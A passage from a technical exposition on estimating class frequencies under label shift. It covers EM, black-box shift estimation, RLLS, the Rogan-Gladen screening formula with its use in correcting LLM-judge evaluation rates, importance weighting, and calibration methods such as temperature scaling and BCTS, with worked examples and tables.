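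### Testing whether the frequencies have changed

Even if the class frequencies haven't changed, an estimate from a finite sample will nearly always differ slightly from the source frequencies. Saerens and colleagues propose a likelihood-ratio test to decide whether the difference is more than chance. The test compares the likelihood of the target cases under the estimated frequencies with their likelihood under the source frequencies.

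At the source frequencies every weight is 1, so the total for each case is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The test statistic is therefore twice the sum of the logarithms of the totals at the estimated weights ŵ:

2 Σᵢ log Σₖ ŵ(k)p(k|xᵢ).

If the frequencies have not changed and the sample is large, this number follows a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are classes. For the two-score test, it is 2(260 log 0.52 + 740 log 1.48), or about 240. With two classes, chance produces a value above 6.6 only 1% of the time, so the frequencies have almost certainly changed. With 1,000 people, the test would be significant at the 1% level if 459 or fewer scored 0.9. A count of 459 corresponds to an estimated sick share of about 45%, down from 50%.

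The calculation assumes label shift and accurate source posteriors. A significant result means that a different mixture of the classes fits the new outputs better than the old mixture does. Covariate shift or a miscalibrated classifier could also produce that result.

### The land-cover problem

Saerens and Decaestecker recall that the method came out of their attempt to label satellite images automatically by type of land cover. The share of each type varied from one map to the next, so a classifier trained on one map was unsuited to another.

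In 2001, Saerens and colleagues tested EM on a satellite image of 1,201 by 1,201 pixels that experts had sorted into 11 classes. They trained a logistic regression on 200 random pixels from each class, so the classes were equally common in the training data, and applied it to the remaining 1.44 million pixels. In the image, class frequencies ranged from 0.1% for coniferous forest to 29.7% for cultivated land.

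EM converged after five iterations. It estimated frequencies of 28.9% for cultivated land and 21.1% for discontinuous urban areas, whose true frequency was 23.1%. The error rate fell from 33.6% to 27.8%, close to the 27.5% that the true frequencies would have given. The best earlier system, an elaborate combination of decision trees that had taken months of work, had an error rate of 32.3%.

The improvement came from the common classes. The error rate for discontinuous urban areas fell from 49.2% to 27.5%, but for roads, which cover 0.7% of the image, it rose from 32.2% to 75.9%. Using the true frequencies would have raised it further, to 85.0%, so the rise was not a failure of EM. Making the fewest mistakes overall requires predicting a rare class only on strong evidence. Someone who needs a road map should still correct the probabilities, but then choose a lower threshold for predicting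 a road.

The researchers drew training and test pixels from the same image, sampling at random within each class, so label shift held by design. The experiment shows that EM can handle a large change in the frequencies of 11 classes, but it did not test whether fields and forests look the same on different maps.

### Experiments on artificial and medical data

Saerens and colleagues also tried EM in the 2002 experiment from the previous section, which used Ringnorm, an artificial data set with 20 features. They compared EM with the standard method of the time, which uses a confusion matrix, on test sets of 1,000 cases. The table gives averages over ten runs for five of the nine target frequencies.

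| True frequency | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 88.6% | 89.9% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% | 89.2% | 89.8% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% |

At a true frequency of 10%, correcting with the EM estimate achieved most of the gain possible with the true frequencies, which gave an accuracy of 94.0%. The confusion-matrix method reached 93.1% despite its worse estimate, so an error of several percentage points in the frequencies lowered accuracy only slightly. The likelihood-ratio test was significant in all ten runs at every changed frequency and in none of the runs at 50%.

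Whenever the frequencies had changed, both methods' average estimates were too close to 50%. Saerens and colleagues attribute this to training on balanced classes, but overconfidence would have the same effect. If the two-score test output 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, EM would estimate that 25.5% of the target were sick, not 20%. The comparison is also dated, because the researchers did not recalibrate the network and they calculated the confusion matrix on the training data, where a network usually looks more accurate than it is.

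They then reduced the training set from 1,000 cases to 100. The average gap between the network's outputs and the ideal posteriors rose from 0.11 to 0.20. With a true target frequency of 20%, the EM estimate rose from 22.0% to 24.9%, and the confusion-matrix estimate from 24.7% to 28.5%. Reducing the target set from 1,000 cases to 100 had little effect on the average estimates. But averages over ten runs don't show how much single estimates vary, which matters to a clinic that has only one sample.

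The last experiment used three medical data sets. The researchers trained networks on 50 cases of each class and tested them where one class made up 20% of the cases. The results are averages over 100 networks for each data set:

| Data set | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy with true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
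| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

EM gave the better estimate on two of the three data sets. Accuracy rose substantially for diabetes and liver disorders, but even with the true frequencies, the networks did not reach the 80% accuracy of always predicting the more common class. These two results are better evidence that EM can estimate frequencies from a weak classifier than that the corrected classifier is useful for diagnosis.

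### Later tests of EM

EM does worse when there are very few labelled cases. In experiments by du Plessis and Sugiyama on six data sets, with ten labelled cases per class and 50 target cases, EM generally had larger errors than methods that directly compare the source and target feature distributions. EM relies entirely on the classifier's estimated posteriors, and ten cases per class are hardly enough to estimate them.

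The number of classes also matters. In *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2022) tested the method on a large public data set, with several kinds of classifier and different amounts of shift. They found that it improved both the estimated frequencies and the posteriors only when there were very few classes and the classifier was calibrated. With more classes or uncalibrated outputs, EM converged more slowly or not at all, and often made both worse. These results are consistent with the proof of concavity, which guarantees that the likelihood has no false peaks. If the posteriors are wrong, the highest point of the likelihood can still be far from the true frequencies.

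Recent work still uses EM as the main benchmark for new methods, after a calibration step that includes a separate correction for each class. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) reports more accurate estimates than EM on two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its method, LEIP, first counts the predicted classes of the cases the classifier is most confident about. It then takes the remaining cases in order of decreasing confidence, corrects each prediction using the counts so far, and adds the most probable class to the counts. A final pass corrects all the predictions using the resulting frequencies and counts the classes again.

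LEIP depends less than EM on the exact probabilities because it uses only the most probable class after each correction, but it needs a classifier whose confident predictions are rarely wrong. Neural networks can meet this requirement on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the two-score test does not. LEIP would count all 260 people with the higher score as sick and estimate that 26% are sick, while EM finds the correct 20%.

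## How does black-box shift estimation work without calibrated probabilities?

EM relies on accurate posteriors, which many classifiers do not provide. Black-box shift estimation (BBSE), the method of Lipton and colleagues, needs only the classifier's predictions and how often it mistakes each class for another. The classifier can be biased or overconfident, and the method doesn't require knowledge of its internals.

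The calculation that introduced EM already works this way. Call a score of 0.9 on the two-score test a positive result, which 90% of sick people, 10% of healthy people and 26% of the target receive. The share of sick people is therefore

(0.26 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.20.

BBSE uses the scores only to sort people into two groups. If the test output 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, EM would estimate a prevalence of 25.5%, but BBSE would still estimate 20%. BBSE would also work if the test's results were swapped. Then 10% of sick people, 90% of healthy people and 74% of the target population would test positive, and the estimate would still be (0.74 − 0.90)/(0.10 − 0.90) = 0.20.

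### From two classes to many

Let ŷ be the class that the classifier predicts. As with any output that depends only on the features, label shift leaves its distribution within each class unchanged: q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y). Adding up over the true classes j gives the share of target cases that the classifier assigns to class i:

q(ŷ=i) = Σⱼ p(ŷ=i|y=j)q(j) = Σⱼ p(ŷ=i, y=j)w(j).

The left-hand side requires no labels, only a count of predictions on target cases. Each p(ŷ=i, y=j) is the share of labelled source cases that belong to class j and receive prediction i, and together these shares form the confusion matrix C. With k classes, there are k equations for k unknown weights, w. If b is the list of target prediction rates, the equations are b = Cw, and the solution is w = C⁻¹b.

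For the two-score test, the equations are

0.45w(sick) + 0.05w(healthy) = 0.26
0.05w(sick) + 0.45w(healthy) = 0.74.

The solution is w(sick) = 0.4 and w(healthy) = 1.6. Multiplying by the source frequencies of 50% gives target frequencies of 20% and 80%.

Lipton and colleagues make three assumptions: label shift holds, every class in the target also occurs in the source, and the confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, the last assumption means only that sick and healthy people test positive at different rates. A developer can check invertibility on labelled source data before deploying the classifier. Under these assumptions, the estimated weights converge to the true ones as the source and target samples grow.

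The derivation assumes slightly less than label shift. The features within a class may change as long as the classifier's error rates for that class do not. BBSE still works, for example, if a hospital buys a scanner that produces slightly brighter images and the classifier's error rates for each class stay the same.

### What the error depends on

Suppose n labelled source cases supply the confusion matrix and m unlabelled target cases supply the prediction rates. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

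‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (A/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m).

The left-hand side is the squared error of the estimated weights, summed over the classes, and A is a constant. The two terms in the second bracket come from sampling noise in the source and the target. A large target sample can't make up for a small source sample, or vice versa. The bound doesn't depend on the number of features, so it is the same whether the inputs are large images or a few symptoms.

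The factor σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. If the weights change by a vector of length 1, the prediction rates change by a vector of length at least σ. When σ is small, two very different sets of class frequencies can produce almost the same predictions, so a little sampling noise can turn one estimate into the other. For the two-score test, σ is 0.4. If 60% of sick people and 40% of healthy people tested positive, σ would be 0.1 and the bound would be 16 times as large. If the classifier cannot distinguish two classes at all, σ is zero.

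σ depends on the source class frequencies as well as the classifier's accuracy. A perfect classifier has a σ equal to the source frequency of the rarest class, so a class that makes up 0.1% of the source limits σ to 0.001. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend collecting equal numbers of each class when it is possible to choose which cases to label. They also suggest choosing the classifier with the largest σ when several are available.

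The factor ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. It is 2.7 for the two-score test and about 101 for the cough outbreak, in which illness became ten times as common. It multiplies only the source term, because an error in a class's measured rates affects the estimate in proportion to that class's weight.

The theorem requires n to exceed 80 log n/σ², which for the two-score test is about 4,200 labelled cases. BBSE gives useful estimates with far fewer, so the bound is better for identifying what increases the error than for predicting its size.

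### Classifiers that never predict a class

The cough classifier gives a 7.5% probability of illness to people who cough and 0.2% to those who do not. Both are below 50%, so it predicts "healthy" for everyone and its confusion matrix has no inverse. This often happens when a class is rare.

The soft variant of BBSE replaces each prediction with the classifier's probabilities and averages them. In the source, the cough classifier gives ill people an average probability of illness of 6.03% and healthy people 0.95%. During the outbreak, its average over everyone is 1.46%. The estimate is

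(1.46 − 0.95)/(6.03 − 0.95) = 0.10,

which is the true frequency. These probabilities need not be calibrated either, because the same distortion affects the source averages and the target average. For the two-score test, soft BBSE gives 20% whether the scores are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.99 and 0.01.

Lipton and colleagues state that the soft matrix is invertible whenever the average probability of each class is higher among cases of that class than among cases of any other class. This is true for two or three classes but can fail for four, as it does with the following average probabilities.

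| True class | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Every class meets the condition, yet a target split evenly between classes 1 and 2 has the same average as one split evenly between classes 3 and 4, which is 0.25 for all four classes. Calculating σ is therefore safer than looking only at the diagonal.

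When the matrix is singular or close to it, one can merge classes that the classifier confuses and estimate their combined frequency. This works if the classifier treats the merged classes alike. Otherwise the error rates of the merged class depend on the mix of classes within it, which may differ in the target. Suppose again that 80% of people with flu, 45% of people with a cold and 10% of healthy people cough, and that flu and colds are equally common in the source. The merged class then has a cough rate of 62.5%. If everyone in the target has a cold, 45% of them cough, and the estimated share of infected people is (0.45 − 0.10)/(0.625 − 0.10), or 67%, instead of 100%.

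Lipton and colleagues also mention the pseudo-inverse, which gives one solution when there are many. Their own algorithm instead sets every weight to 1 if σ falls below a chosen threshold, and so makes no correction.

### Negative weights

The BBSE equations can give negative weights. In the earlier example, where only 80 of 1,000 target patients score 0.9, BBSE estimates the share of sick people as (0.08 − 0.10)/0.80, or −2.5%. EM can't produce a negative share because it averages probabilities.

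Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero because they use the weights to retrain the classifier, and a negative weight would train it to get that class as wrong as possible. The estimated class frequencies then add up to more than 100% (here 0% and 102.5%), so anyone who needs the frequencies themselves must rescale them. A slightly negative estimate usually indicates a rare class and a small sample, while a strongly negative one suggests that the error rates have changed.

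### A regularized version

Azizzadenesheli, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, address the case of few data, in which the measured confusion matrix can be close to singular by chance and its inverse enormous. Their method, RLLS, estimates θ = w − 1, the amount by which each weight differs from 1. It chooses the θ that minimizes

‖Cθ − d‖ + Δ‖θ‖,

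where d is the change in the prediction rates between source and target. The first part asks for weights that explain the change, and the second penalizes large shifts. The factor Δ is a bound on the likely error in the measured confusion matrix.

Because neither length is squared, the penalty works almost like a switch in simple cases. For the two-score test, RLLS gives the same answer as BBSE when Δ is below 0.4, the smallest singular value, and estimates no shift when Δ is above 0.4. This is sensible because an error that large could mean that the true matrix has no inverse.

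A further step sets the final weights to 1 + λθ, with λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 0 leaves the data unweighted, and λ = 1 applies the estimate in full. The error bound for RLLS requires no minimum sample size, and its term for the target sample no longer grows with the number of classes, except through σ.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues tested different values of λ on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used 1,000 source cases, with five of the classes making up 1% each. Unweighted training worked best with very few target cases, an intermediate λ with roughly 10 to 500, and full weights with more than 1,000.

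In the RLLS paper's experiments, RLLS beat BBSE by varying margins, most clearly with large shifts and small samples. Training without any weights sometimes beat both. The penalty worked better at a hundredth of its theoretical size, so the paper recommends choosing it by cross-validation, which makes deriving it from theory somewhat less appealing.

### The first experiments on images

Lipton and colleagues tested BBSE on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They sampled the source and target data with different class frequencies, so the label shift assumption held by design. They used half the training data to fit a small neural network and the other half to measure its confusion matrix.

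The main alternative at the time was kernel mean matching, which chooses weights that make the source features resemble the target features. It requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every case, so it could not handle more than about 8,000 cases. On MNIST, BBSE's error fell faster as the data grew, and on CIFAR-10 kernel mean matching could not run. BBSE did worse than the baseline on extremely small data sets because it has to split the data. The split is unnecessary if the classifier is already in use and was trained on other data.

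These results showed that the method scales to images. They provide less evidence about its accuracy relative to modern alternatives, because the comparison did not include EM with a calibrated network.

### The same formula in epidemiology

Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that the estimator had precursors. Epidemiologists had long faced the same problem with imperfect screening tests. Lipton and colleagues trace the idea to a 1966 pair of papers, the second of which is by Gart and Buck (1966), *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies*. The two-class formula is usually named after Rogan and Gladen (1978), who in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* call the frequency of positive tests a bad estimate of prevalence and give the adjustment:

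prevalence = (r + t − 1)/(s + t − 1).

Here r is the share of people who test positive, s is the sensitivity (the share of sick people who test positive) and t is the specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative). Since 1 − t is the false positive rate, this is the same calculation that opened the section.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. A separate validation study had found that the test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%.

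The corrected prevalence has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from no infections to almost 10%. About 80% of the variance comes from the specificity, which the validation study measured on only 32 people without HIV. One of them tested positive, and if that person had tested negative, the corrected prevalence would be 5.7%. When a condition is rare, most positive results can be false, so a small error in the specificity changes the estimate a lot.

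Edwards and colleagues give the variance as

[r(1 − r)/m + a²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − a)²t(1 − t)/n₀] / (s + t − 1)²,

where a is the corrected prevalence, m the number of people surveyed, and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of sick and healthy people in the validation study. For the two-score test with 1,000 target patients and 500 source patients of each kind, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. It would be 1.7 points if the error rates were known exactly.

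Machine-learning researchers rediscovered the formula at least twice. The confusion-matrix method that Saerens and colleagues compared with EM in 2002 is the same estimator. George Forman, who introduced quantification as a machine-learning task in 2005, called it "adjusted classify and count". Moreo describes BBSE as a rediscovery of Forman's method, and the soft variant also has a precursor from 2010. Lipton and colleagues added the error bound and the evidence that the method works with neural networks on images.

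### Correcting the rates that AI judges report

A recent use of the binary formula is with language models as judges. Developers often ask one model to mark another's answers as correct or incorrect, then report the share marked correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that this share is the r of the screening formula. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones will mark 60% of all answers as correct when only half are. For this judge, the share marked correct is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above.

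This problem is closely related to label shift because researchers usually measure a judge's error rates on an older set of human-labelled answers, where the share of correct answers may be different. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues held the true accuracy of the test answers at 50% and varied that of the labelled answers from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, but several other corrections did not, because they assume that the labelled and test answers have the same accuracy. Chen, Lu and colleagues found in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that those other corrections can be more precise when that assumption holds.

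Lee and colleagues also asked whether a judge is worth using when human labels are already available. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make correcting it with the human labels more precise than simply averaging those labels. The correction makes more sense when the labels come from an earlier data set, because their average then describes the earlier answers rather than the ones being evaluated.

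Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, use the formula to estimate how often two reviewers make the same criticism, using reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs of criticisms. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, it recognized 87.1% of matching pairs and 96.8% of non-matching ones.

| Pair of reviewers | Matching criticisms, raw | Corrected |
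|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 6.0% | 3.4% |
| A human and an AI | 7.5% | 5.1% |
| Two different AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% |

The correction nearly halves the rate for humans, because matches between them are so rare that many of the reported ones must be false. It barely changes the rate for AI models, because their missed and false matches almost cancel out. As a result, the estimated overlap between AI reviewers rises from about 3.5 times the human figure to about 6 times.

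That conclusion depends on the judge making mistakes at the same rate for every kind of pair. None of the 164 labelled pairs was between two humans, and Kim and colleagues call the assumption plausible but untested. If specificity for human pairs were 94% instead of 96.8%, false matches alone could account for all of the 6.0%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models with the same error rates can make a comparison much worse when the judge's error rates differ between them. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions, and Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09 for Gemma, against 1.38 for Qwen, where 1 is no better than chance. The raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen, and the correction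 put it 33 points behind.

The formula divides by s + t − 1, which is small when the judge is poor, so it magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed most of the bias, but the 95% interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting s + t − 1 for each model and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models. The same check is needed when a classifier is used in several hospitals.

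### Frequencies are not yet probabilities

BBSE finds class frequencies without calibrated scores, but correcting the probability of an individual case still requires them. For the version of the two-score test that outputs 0.99 and 0.01, BBSE finds the correct weights, 0.4 and 1.6. Applying them to a score of 0.99 gives 0.396/(0.396 + 0.016), or 96%, but only 69% of the people with that score are sick. The result is too high because the original score should have been 0.9.

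The confusion matrix can partly repair this. In the source, 45% of all people are sick and test positive. Multiplying by w(sick) gives 18% for the target. Since 26% of people in the target test positive, a positive result there means a 69% chance (18/26) of being sick. This is a simple form of recalibration, but it gives everyone with the same predicted class the same probability. The two-score test loses nothing as a result, but a neural network that distinguishes doubtful from clear cases would lose most of that information.

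### Retraining with class weights

Lipton and colleagues retrained the classifier instead of correcting its outputs. During retraining, they multiplied the loss (the penalty for a poor prediction) on each source case by the weight of its class. They did this because the average weighted loss on the source equals the average ordinary loss on the target. If illness has become ten times as common, each ill patient in the training data counts ten times.

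Byrd and Lipton (2018) showed in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that importance weighting often has little effect in deep networks. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but the effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. Differently weighted networks then agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks with the same class weights but different random starting points agreed on 78%, so changing the weights affected predictions no more than changing the starting point.

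A small model can't classify every training case correctly, and the weights determine which cases it gets wrong. A large network can classify them all correctly, which leaves no training errors for the weights to redistribute. Byrd and Lipton draw on earlier proofs that, in linear networks, continued training moves the boundary between two separable classes towards the one with the widest margin. That boundary depends on where the training cases lie and not on their weights.

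Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the training images the wrong label to address the possibility that cats and dogs are perfectly distinguishable, in which case the ideal boundary would not depend on the class frequencies. The network could still memorize all the training images, and the weights still had little effect.

The effect of the weights takes time to fade. A language model that developers usually fine-tune for three or four passes needed more than 100 before its predictions settled. The original BBSE experiments on CIFAR-10 had stopped after ten passes, while some networks in the later study took up to 200 to settle. When Byrd and Lipton repeated the label-shift correction, the weights helped at first, but the benefit then wore off. L2 regularization, which penalizes large network parameters, restored part of the effect, as did batch normalization, but dropout did not. The strength of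 the correction therefore depends on settings that are unrelated to class frequencies. Discarding cases from one class did change the predictions, but it reduced the amount of training data.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally explains why the effect fades. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, 2021) attributes it to the loss function rather than the size of the network. With cross-entropy loss, the penalty for a correctly classified case shrinks roughly like exp(−z) as its margin z grows. Multiplying that penalty by 10 is the same as reducing the margin by log 10, or 2.3, which hardly matters once margins are large. If the loss instead shrinks like 1/z, multiplying it by 10 is the same as dividing the margin by 10, which matters however large the margin is. Losses of this second kind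 are a partial remedy, and improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy.

Correcting the outputs after training avoids the question of when to stop training, and it requires no retraining when the frequencies change again. But the correction adds log w(y) to each logit, so a weight of 10 adds only 2.3. If an overconfident network produces logits that differ by 20 or 30, this changes almost nothing, even when BBSE's weights are exact. The logits must first be rescaled to reflect real uncertainty.

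## What kind of calibration does the correction need?

A miscalibrated classifier can cause errors in both steps of the correction, when EM estimates the class frequencies and when Bayes' rule adjusts each case. Suppose the two-score test from earlier, with half of the source and 20% of the target sick, outputs 0.99 and 0.01 when the correct source probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

| Method | Estimated share of sick people | Corrected probability for the high score |
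|---|---|---|
| EM on the raw scores | 25.5% | 97% |
| BBSE, with its weights applied to the raw scores | 20% | 96% |
| Correct values | 20% | 69% |

With two scores and equally common source classes, EM gives the same prevalence estimate as the Rogan-Gladen formula would with error rates taken from the scores. If the score of 0.99 were right, 99% of sick people and 1% of healthy people would get it, so EM estimates (0.26 − 0.01)/(0.99 − 0.01) = 0.255. BBSE avoids the error in this estimate but not the error in the individual probability, which is about five times as large.

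Underconfidence can harm the estimate more than overconfidence. If the test output 0.8 and 0.2, EM would estimate that (0.26 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 10%, of people are sick, and at 0.74 and 0.26 it would estimate 0%. Overconfidence can never push the estimate above 26%, the share of people with the high score. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* found the same asymmetry in a simulation. Distorting the posteriors made EM's estimates worse, most of all when the posteriors became underconfident, but the estimates stayed far closer to the target frequencies than with no correction.

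Neural networks are usually overconfident. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network. The five-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident. They attribute this to late training, when a network that already classifies almost every training case correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. In one run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on those images got worse.

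### What the theory guarantees

Recall that EM converges to the true weights if the classifier is canonically calibrated on the source and its soft confusion matrix is invertible. The proof by Garg and colleagues also explains why the classifier doesn't have to output the ideal posterior for each case:

1. Treat the classifier's list of probabilities, s = f(x), as the only feature of a case. Label shift holds for this feature too, because it depends only on x.
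2. EM now needs the posterior p(y|s). Canonical calibration means that p(y|s) = s(y), so the classifier's outputs are exactly the posteriors EM needs.
3. With unlimited target data, maximizing the likelihood means finding the class weights that reproduce the distribution of outputs in the target. The true weights reproduce it perfectly, and the invertible matrix rules out any others.

*Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) similarly interprets a canonically calibrated classifier as being as good as the ideal one, provided its outputs still distinguish the classes. This condition is needed because a classifier that outputs the source class frequencies for every input is also canonically calibrated, but EM can't use those outputs to estimate the new class frequencies.

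In practice, no classifier is perfectly calibrated and the target sample is finite. Garg and colleagues bound the resulting error in the weights. Leaving out some detail, the bound has the form

‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ (1/σ) · (A/√m + B·E),

where m is the number of target cases, E is the canonical calibration error on the source, and A and B are constants. As with BBSE, σ is small when the classifier distinguishes the classes poorly. Collecting more target cases shrinks only the first term. If E isn't zero, the estimate can settle on the wrong answer however many cases there are.

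Recalibrating the classifier on labelled source cases reduces E to the lowest value the chosen recalibration formula can reach, plus a sampling error that shrinks as the number of labelled cases grows. If the formula has too few parameters, E can stay large no matter how many labelled cases are used.

### Two Gaussians

Garg and colleagues also work out a case in which the error has an exact formula. Each case has one measurement x, which follows a normal distribution with variance 1 around μ in class 0 and around −μ in class 1. The classes are equally common in the source, and class 0 makes up a share α of the target. The classifier looks only at the sign of x. It gives class 0 a probability of c when x is at least zero, and 1 − c otherwise. Let P be the share of class 0 with x at least zero, which is the value c should have. The error in EM's estimate of α is then

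|(1 − 2α)(P − c)/(1 − 2c)|.

Setting μ to 1.28 gives P = 0.9, which makes this the two-score test. With c = 0.99 and α = 0.2, the error is 0.6 × 0.09/0.98, or 5.5 percentage points, as in the table above.

The factor P − c is the miscalibration. If a classifier of this kind distinguishes the classes at all, the error under a shift is zero only when c equals P. The factor 1 − 2α is the size of the shift. When the target is as balanced as the source, the error is zero for any c, so testing EM on unshifted data would not reveal the miscalibration.

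### Weaker calibration is not enough

Even when a classifier is calibrated for each class separately, EM can estimate the wrong class frequencies. The counterexample by Garg and colleagues resembles the three-class example from the first section, but the classifier outputs the probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 in each of their six orders. When it outputs (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), for example, the true proportions are (0.2, 0.1, 0.7). If the classes make up 80%, 10% and 10% of the target data, EM with unlimited data estimates the first frequency almost correctly but puts the other two at about 8.5% and 11.3%.

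The error is modest here, so the example proves that class-by-class calibration is insufficient without showing that it is useless.

### Four ways to recalibrate

The usual remedy keeps the trained network fixed and adjusts its logits z(y) before the softmax turns them into probabilities. The adjustment has a few parameters, which one fits by minimizing log loss on held-out source cases, meaning labelled cases the network did not train on. The table lists four versions of the adjustment for a problem with k classes.

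| Method | Adjusted logit of class y | Fitted numbers | With 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | z(y)/T | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling without bias terms | v(y)z(y) | k | 10 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS) | z(y)/T + b(y) | k + 1 | 11 |
| Vector scaling | v(y)z(y) + b(y) | 2k | 20 |

A temperature T above 1 moves the logits closer together, which makes the probabilities less extreme. The bias b(y) raises or lowers the probability of class y for every input. Vector scaling also gives each class its own scale v(y). Adding the same number to all the biases doesn't change the probabilities, so one bias is redundant. BCTS therefore has k free parameters, and vector scaling has 2k − 1.

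Platt scaling, a 1999 method for two classes, fits a logistic regression to the classifier's score. Guo and colleagues extended it to temperature scaling and vector scaling, and Alexandari and colleagues added the two versions in between. With two classes, BCTS is the same as Platt scaling.

Some classifiers provide only probabilities, not logits. Temperature scaling and BCTS give identical results with the logarithms of the probabilities, because these differ from the logits by the same amount for every class, and that amount cancels in the softmax. It doesn't cancel in vector scaling, which multiplies each class's logit by a different factor.

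The label-shift correction adds log w(y) to each logit. The bias terms have the same form, so they can absorb a difference in class frequencies between the training and calibration data. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) uses biases alone for this purpose, but it also fits scales in its CIFAR-10 experiments because the network was miscalibrated even without a shift.

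### Why one temperature leaves a class over-predicted

At the temperature with the lowest log loss, one equation holds on the calibration data: the average logit of the true class equals the average logit that the adjusted probabilities would lead one to expect. Nothing in this equation forces the average probability of each class to match how often the class occurs. A fitted bias does. The log loss is lowest with respect to b(y) only when

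average of p(y|x) over the calibration cases = share of calibration cases in class y.

BCTS and vector scaling satisfy this equation for every class. The equation is still a much weaker condition than canonical calibration, which requires that, among all cases given the same list of predicted probabilities, each class occurs as often as the list predicts.

Suppose the two-score test comes from a source where only 10% of people are sick, and outputs 0.99 and 0.01 as before. Of 1,000 people, 180 get the high score, and 90 of them are sick. The other 820 get the low score, and 10 of them are sick. The correct probabilities are 50% for the high score and 1.2% for the low score.

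Temperature scaling can only move the two scores towards or away from 0.5 by equal amounts. The test's most probable class is right for 900 of the 1,000 people, so the log loss is lowest at scores of 0.9 and 0.1, with a temperature of about 2.1. The test is then no longer overconfident about its most probable class. But its average probability of sickness has risen from 18.6% to 24.4%, more than double the true 10%, mainly because 820 people now get 0.1 instead of 0.01. BCTS fits the same temperature and also subtracts 2.2 from everyone's log-odds of being sick, which gives the correct probabilities of 50% and 1.2%.

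Alexandari and colleagues measured this kind of bias on CIFAR-10 by comparing the average predictions with the true class proportions on test images that had the same class frequencies as the calibration images. BCTS and vector scaling had significantly less bias than the two methods without bias terms.

### Which source frequencies EM should use

Alexandari and colleagues take EM's source frequencies from the average calibrated prediction instead of the labels, because otherwise EM can estimate a shift where there is none. EM's first round returns the average prediction, so if the starting frequencies differ from that average, the estimate changes even if the population hasn't.

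The following table shows the results of applying EM to the test from the source where 10% of people are sick. The third column gives the estimated weight of sickness when the target is identical to the source, and the last two columns are for a target where 20% are sick.

| Recalibration | Source frequency of sickness | Weight, no change | Weight, sickness doubled | Corrected high score, sickness doubled |
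|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10%, from labels | 2.0 | 2.9 | 99.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 10%, from labels | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Temperature scaling | 24.4%, from predictions | 1.0 | 1.5 | 94% |
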